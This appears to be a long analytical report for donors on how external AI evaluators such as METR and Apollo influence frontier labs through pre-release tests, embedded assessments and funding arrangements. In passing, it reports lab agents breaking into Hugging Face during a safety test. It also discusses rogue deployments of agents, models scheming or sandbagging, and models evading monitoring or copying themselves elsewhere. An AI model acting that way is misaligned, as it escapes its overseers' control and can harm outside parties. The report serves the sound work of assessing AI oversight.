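The joint research is still better evidence of influence than most of the single evaluations. OpenAI contributed its own staff and training infrastructure, let Apollo read reasoning it normally keeps private, and renewed the partnership afterwards. In April 2025, it had also added sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards to its Preparedness Framework as research areas. OpenAI links this addition to its work on scheming in general, so Apollo may deserve some of the credit. However, the announcement describes experimental versions of two models, and OpenAI didn't say it would train any released model the same way.

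### Why a lab grants access

A lab may give an evaluator access to a model before release because it values the findings, because it values being able to name the evaluator, or because it is following law or custom. A lab can have more than one of these motives, but a donor would expect somewhat different behaviour from the lab under each.

A lab that wants the findings is likely to give access early, share sensitive information and go back to the evaluator when something is unclear. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include frontier labs, lists three uses for outside assessments. They can confirm a lab's own work, test its claims by different methods, or supply expertise that the lab lacks. The third use should give the evaluator the most opportunity to influence a decision, because the lab can't easily produce the answer itself. An assessment that checks the lab's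 own work can catch mistakes, but if the lab was right, the decision will stay the same.

If a lab mainly wants to use the evaluator's name, brief access just before launch is enough. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions METR in its second paragraph, directly after noting that this was the company's first release since it called for slowing down frontier AI. The mention had some publicity value, but a lab that cared about METR's findings would probably name METR too, so a donor can learn little from it about whether publicity or the findings mattered more to Anthropic.

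Since 2023, law and custom have given labs more reason to allow outside evaluation. The Seoul commitments include it, the EU Code expects it, and a newer standard called AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for it. None of these existed when OpenAI let METR test GPT-4, so they can't explain that decision, but they could easily explain why a lab invites an evaluator now. The Frontier Model Forum also notes that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. When a lab needs an outside evaluator, its choice of METR or Apollo is therefore weaker evidence of their influence than it would be if there were many qualified evaluators.

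Suppose, with invented figures, that a donor starts out thinking each of the three motives is equally likely to be OpenAI's main reason for working with METR. OpenAI then shares raw reasoning and reports of internal incidents. The donor thinks a lab would do this 60% of the time if it mainly wanted the findings, 20% if it mainly wanted the name, and 30% if it was mainly following law or custom. The probabilities of the three motives become 55%, 18% and 27%. Sharing sensitive information should make a donor think it more likely that the lab mainly wants the findings, since a lab that only wanted publicity could have offered much less.

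The visible effects of the evaluations above are mostly on system cards and on what labs tell evaluators. Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4 and its joint research with OpenAI are the most likely to have changed a model. None of these cases provides good public evidence that METR or Apollo delayed or stopped a release.

This record is too limited to show that labs would ignore an alarming result. Most of METR's conclusions were reassuring, and a lab may well not disclose that it postponed a release.

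### METR's case against relying on tests at release

METR itself thinks tests at release are an inadequate basis for managing AI risk. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (METR, 2025) compares them to crash tests for cars and trials of medical devices, which make sense when the main danger is to the product's users. A powerful AI model can also be dangerous while it is still inside the company. Thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and the model may pursue goals nobody intended, perhaps by sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere.

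A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of this. A lab can withdraw a model from the public or stop using it internally, but somebody can steal the weights as long as they exist. METR would put more emphasis on forecasting what a model will be able to do before training it, and on testing for dangerous abilities before staff use it widely. It also wants labs to improve their security and monitoring, and to tell the public more about unreleased models.

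The GPT-5 evaluation had this problem. METR pointed out that by the time it got access, the best time to act on any serious risk it found would already have passed. A more dramatic example came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Axios took this as a sign that some of the most dangerous behaviour can appear during testing. Axios also reported that rapid development and rising computing costs were squeezing outside evaluators, which makes it more important to choose worthwhile tests.

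METR considers testing before release necessary, and such tests can prevent harm by outsiders who would use a model for cybercrime or to learn about weapons. An evaluator can also partly make up for late access by leaving a margin for more capable models. METR judged that its conclusions about GPT-5 would probably hold for a somewhat better model, and for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it extrapolated the trend in time horizons six months ahead. A test of one model then serves as an early test of the next, unless progress suddenly accelerates, which METR could not rule out.

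Leaving a margin for greater ability doesn't help if a model has learned to hide its intentions. In its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether training is making models better at evading a lab's monitoring. Finding that out requires deep access to the lab's internal systems.

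## Reading access inside the company

In early 2026, METR began to examine how AI companies used their own models. Until then, a lab had usually given METR a model to find out what it could do. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) likewise defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models. A year later, OpenAI was preparing to let outsiders work on its premises and study how it trains and monitors its models.

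Outsiders who can see how a company works have more chances to influence it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. For example, its monitors may not cover every internal use, or its staff may respond badly to a warning. A lab can often fix such problems without delaying a release, so it may be more willing to act on them than on a bad test result the week before launch.

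### METR's pilot with four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how staff monitored the models and the pace of progress.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the ability, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made stopping it a high priority.

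The answer to this question depends partly on the company's monitoring, so no test of a single model could have provided it. METR says its access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It also says it didn't design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and a company could have withdrawn without telling the public.

The pilot's effect on the four companies is harder to see. METR wrote a private report for each one, and a donor would most like to know whether the companies followed any advice in those reports. At least one part of METR's method outlasted the pilot, since OpenAI updated the pilot's questionnaire for METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

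A METR researcher found weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring while testing it in a separate project that an Anthropic employee had started. The researcher spent three weeks inside the company, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). Engineers are more likely to have acted on the findings because the idea for the test came from Anthropic.

METR also reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the wording of the questions. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, listed revised thresholds for automated AI research. Drafts or emails showing that Anthropic revised them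 to answer METR's objections would be much better evidence of influence than the access itself.

### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They studied how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together, and METR published the results on 26 August.

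The investigators had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, doesn't regard this as a complete study. The criticism seems fair, though six days was very little time for people to read everything themselves.

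The two return visits are weak evidence that OpenAI valued the work, since the original two days may have been too few. The investigation may have had more effect on what evaluators asked for next. When METR proposed a broader alignment assessment in October, it wanted to analyse incidents inside the company and used Hugging Face as its example.

### The September pledges

In September Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same level of access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

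Anthropic acted first, deciding to give six METR researchers employee-level access. By 16 October, Global Security Mag was publishing reactions. John Strand, who runs a security company, called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thought six people would struggle to keep up with a frontier lab's internal risk reviews, training records, incident reports and test results while also designing their own evaluations. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank examination, and Krell replied that large banks have teams of resident examiners who follow processes established over decades.

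Krell's objection is stronger against a clean verdict than against a claim of influence, because six people can't establish that a frontier lab has no serious safety problem, but they may well find one that its staff had missed.

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well, and a checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

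| Arrangement | People and timing | Materials | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers, announced in October | Employee-level access | How good are Anthropic's safety practices, and how large are the risks? |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data and results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI detect it? |
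| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments planned, the second still under negotiation | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected evaluations, past transcripts, safety documents, approved staff | How well do OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture problems such as deception? |
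| Goodfire at OpenAI | An embedded team of researchers | Models' internal workings during training | What is going wrong in training, and how can OpenAI fix it? |

Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the agreements would give assessors deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI points out that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and says it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't already approved, and METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

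Critics compare these terms with an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who has worked at METR and founded the research group Nightingale, notes that no assessor can read employees' messages on OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because the information is unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

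The critics are right that the access granted so far falls short of the wording of Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR's assessment is less expansive than METR had proposed. It is less clear whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or is still moving towards fulfilling it. Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators and one of three safety staff whom OpenAI later dismissed, thinks the company wants to "quietly walk back" an overpromise. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a longer assessment in early 2027, with broader access and information on how test results affect release decisions. If they do so as described, Korbak's interpretation will look less likely.

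Mikita Balesni, another of the three, recalls outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why anyone had to negotiate when Altman had already promised employee-like access. His account suggests that the auditors were pushing for more than they got. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI agreed to a single training run. A donor can learn something about the limits of METR's influence from that difference.

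### How much assurance the pilots can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels. Each level describes how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions about a company.

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Responses and reasoning from several versions of a system, some internal information, written statements by the company | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
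| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, past incidents, interviews across several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All model internals, any system or decision, internal communications about safety | Collusion between several parties, or compromised monitoring |
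| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 already achievable and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but didn't think the two highest levels were feasible yet. They very roughly estimated that an AAL-1 engagement could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement $1 million or more.

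The Frontier Risk Report seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR looked at whole companies and learned about internal incidents, both of which go beyond AAL-1, but the assessment window was only a month and much of the evidence came from the companies. The Hugging Face investigation doesn't fit the scale well, because it covered one event and was shorter than even an AAL-1 audit.

Among the agreements at OpenAI, Apollo's comes closest to AAL-2. It lasts four months and includes access to training data, checkpoints and flagged behaviour. But an AAL-2 auditor would also interview people in security, policy and product teams and read records of how the company makes decisions, whereas Apollo is investigating four claims about subversion. Transluce will see the kind of safety documents that AAL-2 requires, but its stay will be the length of an AAL-1 audit.

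METR could investigate deeply at OpenAI, but only within one training run. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. For instance, METR might find little misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run while a different model, with wider permissions inside the company, was misbehaving. METR's position at Anthropic more plausibly qualifies as AAL-2. If employee-level access includes internal messages about safety, it also has one feature of AAL-3, although an AAL-3 auditor would stay for years and could examine anything.

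A higher level doesn't necessarily mean more influence. Goodfire's work will give the public little assurance, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. But those researchers plan to use the findings to improve safety, so Goodfire could change more at OpenAI than an assessor who writes mainly for the public. Brundage and colleagues also point out that auditors and companies work together in practice, which gives a company the chance to fix problems before publication. A public report may therefore be reassuring because the assessment behind it led the company to change a great deal.

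### Persuasion or pressure

Evaluators had argued for years that tests at release were not enough, but the embedded assessments came only after the Hugging Face attack and the public criticism that followed. OpenAI also links its November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September in which it accepted independent assessment of its safety controls. ITPro interprets that link as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act.

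The dates rule out some explanations. METR's pilot took place months before the attack, so the attack can't be why four companies joined it. Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR, helped structure the pilot and negotiate the agreements, which suggests that the companies agreed to the terms through negotiation rather than under orders. The accord can't explain Altman's pledge either, because he made the pledge more than two weeks before it. An obvious immediate cause is Anthropic's pledge, which he was matching. California sued OpenAI over alleged losses of control in the same week as the November announcement, which was also too late to explain Altman's pledge, though OpenAI may have expected legal trouble.

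OpenAI's own publications support the explanation that it acted under pressure. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, which OpenAI published on 29 May 2026, still described independent evaluations as tests of frontier models, even though the company had recently taken part in METR's company-level pilot. OpenAI had evidently been willing to try the idea once without making it central to its approach to outside evaluation. Less than four months later, after the attack, Altman promised outsiders the same access as an employee.

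Evaluators therefore probably persuaded OpenAI to join the pilot, and the incidents and Anthropic's pledge probably then led it to go much further. Several kinds of evidence could strengthen or overturn this view.

- **Plans from before July.** A budget or draft contract for embedded assessors, written before the attack, would suggest that OpenAI already meant to invite them.
- **The requests OpenAI granted.** If the evaluators' arguments convinced OpenAI, it should grant things that matter to them even when the public hardly notices, such as freedom to talk to staff. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
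- **Other labs.** Companies under less public pressure would have to be convinced some other way. If they also embed evaluators, persuasion becomes more plausible.
- **What happens once attention fades.** METR tentatively plans another assessment like its pilot in late 2026, and Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027.

Suppose a donor is 40% confident that persuasion, rather than pressure, was the main reason for the November agreements. The donor thinks Transluce's follow-up has a 70% chance of going ahead with broader access if the main reason was persuasion, and 35% if it was pressure. The donor's confidence in persuasion should then rise to 57% if the follow-up goes ahead with broader access, and fall to 24% if it doesn't. These probabilities are invented. A new scandal before then would make the follow-up less informative, because OpenAI would again be under pressure to continue.

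### When having a design ready is influence

Pressure can make a lab act without determining what it does. After the attack, OpenAI could have ordered more model tests, published an internal review, or hired a consultancy to check its paperwork. Instead, it eventually agreed to on-site assessments by organisations that had spent years working out what they would need to see. If those organisations' work made this response possible, or better than the alternatives, they influenced OpenAI even though they didn't create the pressure.

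There are some signs that this happened. OpenAI says the assessors contributed to its protocols, which cover secure on-site work, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods between jobs. Brundage and colleagues, who included staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, had recommended provisions of all these kinds in January. But the agreement is only broad, and the paper borrows heavily from older forms of auditing, where OpenAI's lawyers could have found the same ideas.

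OpenAI's footnote about METR is more specific. OpenAI describes the assessment's scope by how it differs from METR's proposal, so the proposal was at least the starting point for comparison. The proposal dates from October, so it can't have persuaded Altman to make his September pledge, but it could have shaped how OpenAI acted on that pledge.

An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose the November assessments are worth 10 units. Suppose also that without the evaluators' earlier work, there is a 90% chance that pressure would still have led OpenAI to let outsiders in, but under a hastily designed arrangement worth only 5 units. The expected value without their work is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 units, so their influence is worth 5.5. A donor who asked only whether OpenAI would have let anyone in would credit the evaluators with a 10% chance of making the difference, or 1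 unit.

The result depends mostly on how good the hasty arrangement would have been. If it would have been worth 9 units instead of 5, the evaluators' influence falls to 1.9. A donor with a contact at OpenAI should therefore ask what other responses the company considered after the attack, and who would have carried them out.

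## Reading contracts, grants and free computing

Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to evaluate its models from inside the company, while METR planned to do similar work there at its own expense. Anthropic welcomed both, so a donor can't use payment to tell which evaluators a lab takes seriously. A payment does show that the lab wants something, but that may be the evaluator's reputation rather than its findings, and the evaluation reduces risk only if the lab then changes its behaviour.

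Labs and their staff support outside organisations in five main ways.

| Support | Who chooses the recipient | What it shows | What a donor should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee for a service | The lab | The lab wants a particular piece of work | What did the lab do with the work? |
| Research grant | The lab | The lab wants more research on a topic, or wants people to see it paying for some | Has the lab used the results? |
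| Pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Reviewers liked the proposal | Who manages the fund? |
| Donation by lab staff | Individual employees | Some people in the industry think well of the organisation | Are any of the donors senior enough to affect its access? |
| Free model use | The lab | The lab will help when it costs little | Could the organisation manage without it? |

A fee is better evidence of what a lab values than a grant or free computing. If a lab pays $500,000 for an evaluation, the evaluation is probably worth at least that much to the lab, though some or all of that value may be publicity. A project that earns a fee may also not need a donor. If the lab would have paid for all of it, a gift may only save the lab money.

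A research grant is weaker evidence of the lab's own plans. Anthropic, for example, launched a $5 million programme for outside research into how AI affects users' wellbeing, and it also gives grantees technical support and access to its models. Grantees work independently and publish their tests for any developer to use. A grantee can truthfully say that Anthropic funded its work, but it has influenced Anthropic only if the company used the tests and changed something as a result.

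### METR refuses payment

METR doesn't accept compensation for assessing risks from frontier models. It evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It also took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. METR argues that independent funding lets it pursue the research it considers most promising and helps keep that research accurate.

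METR now refuses any donation made by a frontier lab's employees or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it said it was open to donations from lab employees as long as they made up less than half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. Transluce got 38% of its 2025 revenue from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. That share would have been within METR's old limit, but an organisation with METR's current policy would have to refuse all of it.

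The new rule doesn't cover investors in labs. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Tallinn was funding work on AI risk long before Anthropic existed, so his support for METR is easy to explain without supposing he wants to protect an investment. But a donor who cares about financial ties should ask about investors as well as employees.

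METR also still accepts free use of the labs' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. It calls the amount "significant" but doesn't put a value on it. Several labs have kept providing access when METR had no evaluation under way. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that this support and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies.

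METR could probably now afford much of this computing. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR announced in August with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. But METR can't buy access to an unreleased model if the lab doesn't want to grant it, so paying for its own computing would remove only the smaller of the two incentives it disclosed.

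Free use of a lab's models is very weak evidence of influence. A lab gives up far less by letting researchers use a model than by holding the model back because of what they find. xAI is among the companies that have given METR access and computing, despite the gaps in its safety policy.

Under METR's policy, donors pay for evaluations that some of the world's most valuable companies could easily afford. In return, METR doesn't have to sell its next project to the company it has just examined. Whether this is a good use of donors' money depends on how much payment would distort METR's work, and on whether anyone else would do equally independent work without donations.

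### Apollo expects to be paid

Apollo Research takes nearly the opposite view. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should become a thriving industry modelled on larger, established ones, and that evaluators should be fairly compensated. Apollo therefore generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, at least until the field develops better arrangements.

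To protect its independence, Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome of its work and any work that would misrepresent its results. It also takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in such an organisation has to stay out of the evaluation.

These rules deal well with explicit bribes, but an evaluator may also worry about whether a client will come back, even if the contract doesn't mention the findings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC whether an auditor would stop getting work after an unfavourable report.

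In January 2026, Apollo left its nonprofit sponsor and became a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) said that demand for its evaluations was growing quickly and a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. The company raised seed money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y and set up a separate team to build products, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents that write code. Philanthropy would continue to fund some of its research and governance work.

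Apollo reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board is that large, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. He is unlikely to defer to the labs, but the board had three seats at the time of the announcement, so the other two directors could outvote him unless Apollo's rules gave him a veto.

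The monitoring business gives Apollo two new, conflicting incentives. Apollo is looking for customers among the companies that develop or use the most advanced agents, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with labs. But its tools will be more attractive if people believe that agents are likely to scheme, so an investor in Apollo might welcome an alarming finding that a lab would dislike. A donor can't assume that any bias in Apollo's work favours the labs.

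The conversion also raises a question about past donations, because Open Philanthropy had given Apollo millions of dollars as a nonprofit project, and some of the intellectual property from that period was now going to a company with private investors. The new company bought the property at a value set by an outside firm that Apollo hired. Apollo planned for the nonprofit to spend its remaining funds on related work, such as building up the field of evaluations. This arrangement seems reasonable, but the announcement omits the price and the size of the investment round, both of which a large donor should ask for.

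### An industry fund, a consultancy and a mathematics benchmark

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund supports outside research with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists. It began with over $10 million. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, one group of 11 recipients got more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. The fund chose them from over 100 proposals.

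Apollo was among the 11, with a project on monitors that detect scheming without seeing inside a model. Winning a competition like this is reasonable evidence that reviewers thought the research was good, but much weaker evidence that Apollo influenced OpenAI or Anthropic, because nobody at either company had to use the monitors. Apollo's rules may also have a gap, since it refuses separate grants from labs it evaluates but received this one from a fund that some of those labs had paid into.

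Accenture's agreement with Anthropic involves much larger sums. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity in this area. Accenture describes its commitment more broadly, as investment in AI safety. Neither company describes the $1 billion as the price of the evaluations. Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

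Accenture reported revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it hardly depends on this contract. Its other business with Anthropic is a more serious concern. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Accenture helps promote Anthropic's products to other businesses. A damaging report about Claude could make those products harder to sell. NPR found that the companies' press releases about the evaluations didn't address this possible conflict of interest.

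When Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, it was still in talks with METR about embedded work that METR would fund itself. If Accenture and METR examine similar questions, donors will be able to compare how critical their reports are and what Anthropic changes in response. The comparison would be rough, because METR has far more experience judging whether AI systems might escape human control.

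FrontierMath shows why a donor needs to know whether a lab paid for someone's work before interpreting the lab's use of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, made this set of very difficult mathematics problems to test AI models. Epoch presented it in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. It disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, up from about 2% for earlier models.

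Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions under a verbal agreement not to train on them. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (2025), Epoch said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and that Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50. It didn't say how much OpenAI had paid.

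None of this proves that OpenAI's money changed Epoch's findings, and Epoch has published an unflattering result about its funder's model. In April 2025, it tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below the figure OpenAI had announced, though differences in the model, the computing power and the problems could explain the gap.

The secrecy matters more for a claim of influence. A company will usually use a test it has commissioned, so OpenAI's use of FrontierMath in a major launch should hardly change a donor's view of Epoch's influence. But someone who didn't know about the contract could have taken that use as evidence that Epoch's work had persuaded the company. Besides, FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, and a high score doesn't require a lab to do anything about safety.

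### Evidence that the payer affects the findings

The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year randomised trial with the state's pollution regulator. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its pollution and reported the results to the regulator.

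The trial covered 473 plants. About half kept the existing system, and the others had a new one with four differences:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. When the engineers measured it, 59% of plants were over the limit. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference wasn't only due to honest firms joining the trial.

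Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly through reductions at the worst polluters. More truthful audits therefore led to less pollution, and AI evaluators would like to be able to show this kind of result.

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and supervised at the same time. A central fund without the repeat measurements might have achieved much less. The problem could be worse in AI evaluation, because evaluators disagree about how to test for scheming, and two competent teams may reach different conclusions. An engineer checking a pollution audit can measure the chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit. The Gujarat regulator could also punish a plant for breaking that limit, while an AI lab can often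 decide for itself what to do about an outside report. But the problem could also be smaller in AI evaluation, because METR and Apollo publish much of their work under their own names and other researchers may notice mistakes.

The results still weaken Apollo's comparison with established industries. Gujarat's auditing industry was large, paid and officially recognised, yet it produced false reports. METR avoids the payment problem, but a lab still chooses whether to invite it, and the trial, among other changes, stopped plants from choosing their auditors. An evaluator that refuses a lab's money still isn't fully independent if the lab can stop working with it because of its criticism.

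A donor should therefore be more sceptical of a reassuring finding from a paid evaluator than of an alarming one. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4. This advice went against Anthropic's immediate interests, and Apollo had not yet started its monitoring business. Even if Anthropic paid for the evaluation, the payment would not explain the advice well.

### Ways to make evaluators more independent

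Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at roughly $10 million to $50 million, close to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period.

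They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start by expanding its AI Safety Fund, and they cite its original manager, the Meridian Institute, as a precedent for independent administration. But Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum, an industry body, now manages the fund itself. The fund pays for research projects rather than assessments of the Forum's members. Expanding it without restoring independent management would leave evaluators dependent on the industry as a whole instead of on one lab.

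Pooling the money also doesn't guarantee access. A lab that disliked the fund's choice could delay, restrict the materials or refuse to cooperate. Someone with authority over the lab would have to require it to admit the chosen evaluator. Kokotajlo told NPR that the law should make outside evaluations compulsory and specify their extent. No law did so at the time; the EU's AI Act only recommends them. Random assignment would be difficult for now in any case, because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide and few of them could do every kind of test.

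Several American states are trying the weaker remedy of licensing or registering evaluators. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom promotes the idea, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could start "rubber-stamping" to keep labs' business. California has adopted a framework for such evaluators and a registry of AI auditors. Licensing can exclude incompetent firms, but the Gujarat regulator had certified its auditors too. Licensing is unlikely to solve the problem if labs can still choose the most agreeable licensed evaluator.

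The AEF-1 standard, to which METR staff contributed, relies mainly on disclosure, including of the terms of the work and conflicts of interest. When SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, evaluated OpenAI's Astra model, it disclosed under the standard that OpenAI had agreed to five business days and provided four. The standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work.

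Astra's case shows that disclosure can inform donors but can't force a lab to do much. A donor who reads that SecureBio had four days will know not to treat its evaluation as thorough. But OpenAI still got an outside evaluation before the release, and SecureBio had no way to make it wait another 16 days. AEF-1 could have more effect if evaluators refused to start work until a lab met its conditions, but a lab might then turn to a less demanding evaluator.

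In September, more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter on the independence of embedded evaluators. It set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or reward it for particular findings. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic seems to break the second condition. Apollo could break it too if a lab became a major customer for its monitoring tools. METR appears to meet all three.

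The letter doesn't rule out ordinary fees, so Apollo could charge for evaluations and still meet its conditions. It also wouldn't stop a lab from rewarding an evaluator informally with free computing or early access. The second condition is still useful, because it is easier to check whether a consultancy sells a lab's products than whether its evaluators softened a report. The usual warning is the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning millions from it in consulting fees while failing to expose its fraud.

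### What to ask to see in the accounts

Published accounts can understate how much an organisation depends on labs. Suppose a nonprofit has a cash income of $10 million, including $1 million in lab fees and $3 million in donations from lab employees. It also gets free use of models that would have cost $2 million at public prices. It could say that labs provide 10% of its income. But with the employees' donations and free computing included, labs and their staff provide half of its $12 million in total resources. The public price may overstate what the computing is worth to the nonprofit, but 50% is a better guide than 10% to what it could lose by offending the industry.

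A donor should ask for:

- **Income by source for the last three years.** This should separate fees, grants, pooled funds and donations, and name each lab. It should also give the total from lab employees and identify large gifts from people with investments in labs.
- **Free computing at public prices.** The organisation should say how much it used for evaluating the lab that supplied it, how much for other work, and what it would do if the lab stopped.
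- **The payment terms of each contract.** These include what the lab bought, when it pays, whether any payment depends on the findings, and whether the lab has other business with the organisation.
- **Contracts that ended.** A lab that pays for more work after an embarrassing report gives better evidence that it values the findings than one that renews after a favourable report. If several labs left after criticism, the donor should ask whether the organisation has since become gentler.
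- **Separate accounts for donated and commercial work.** If the organisation sells products, a donor should be able to see which costs the gift would cover, who owns the results, and whether investors could profit from them.

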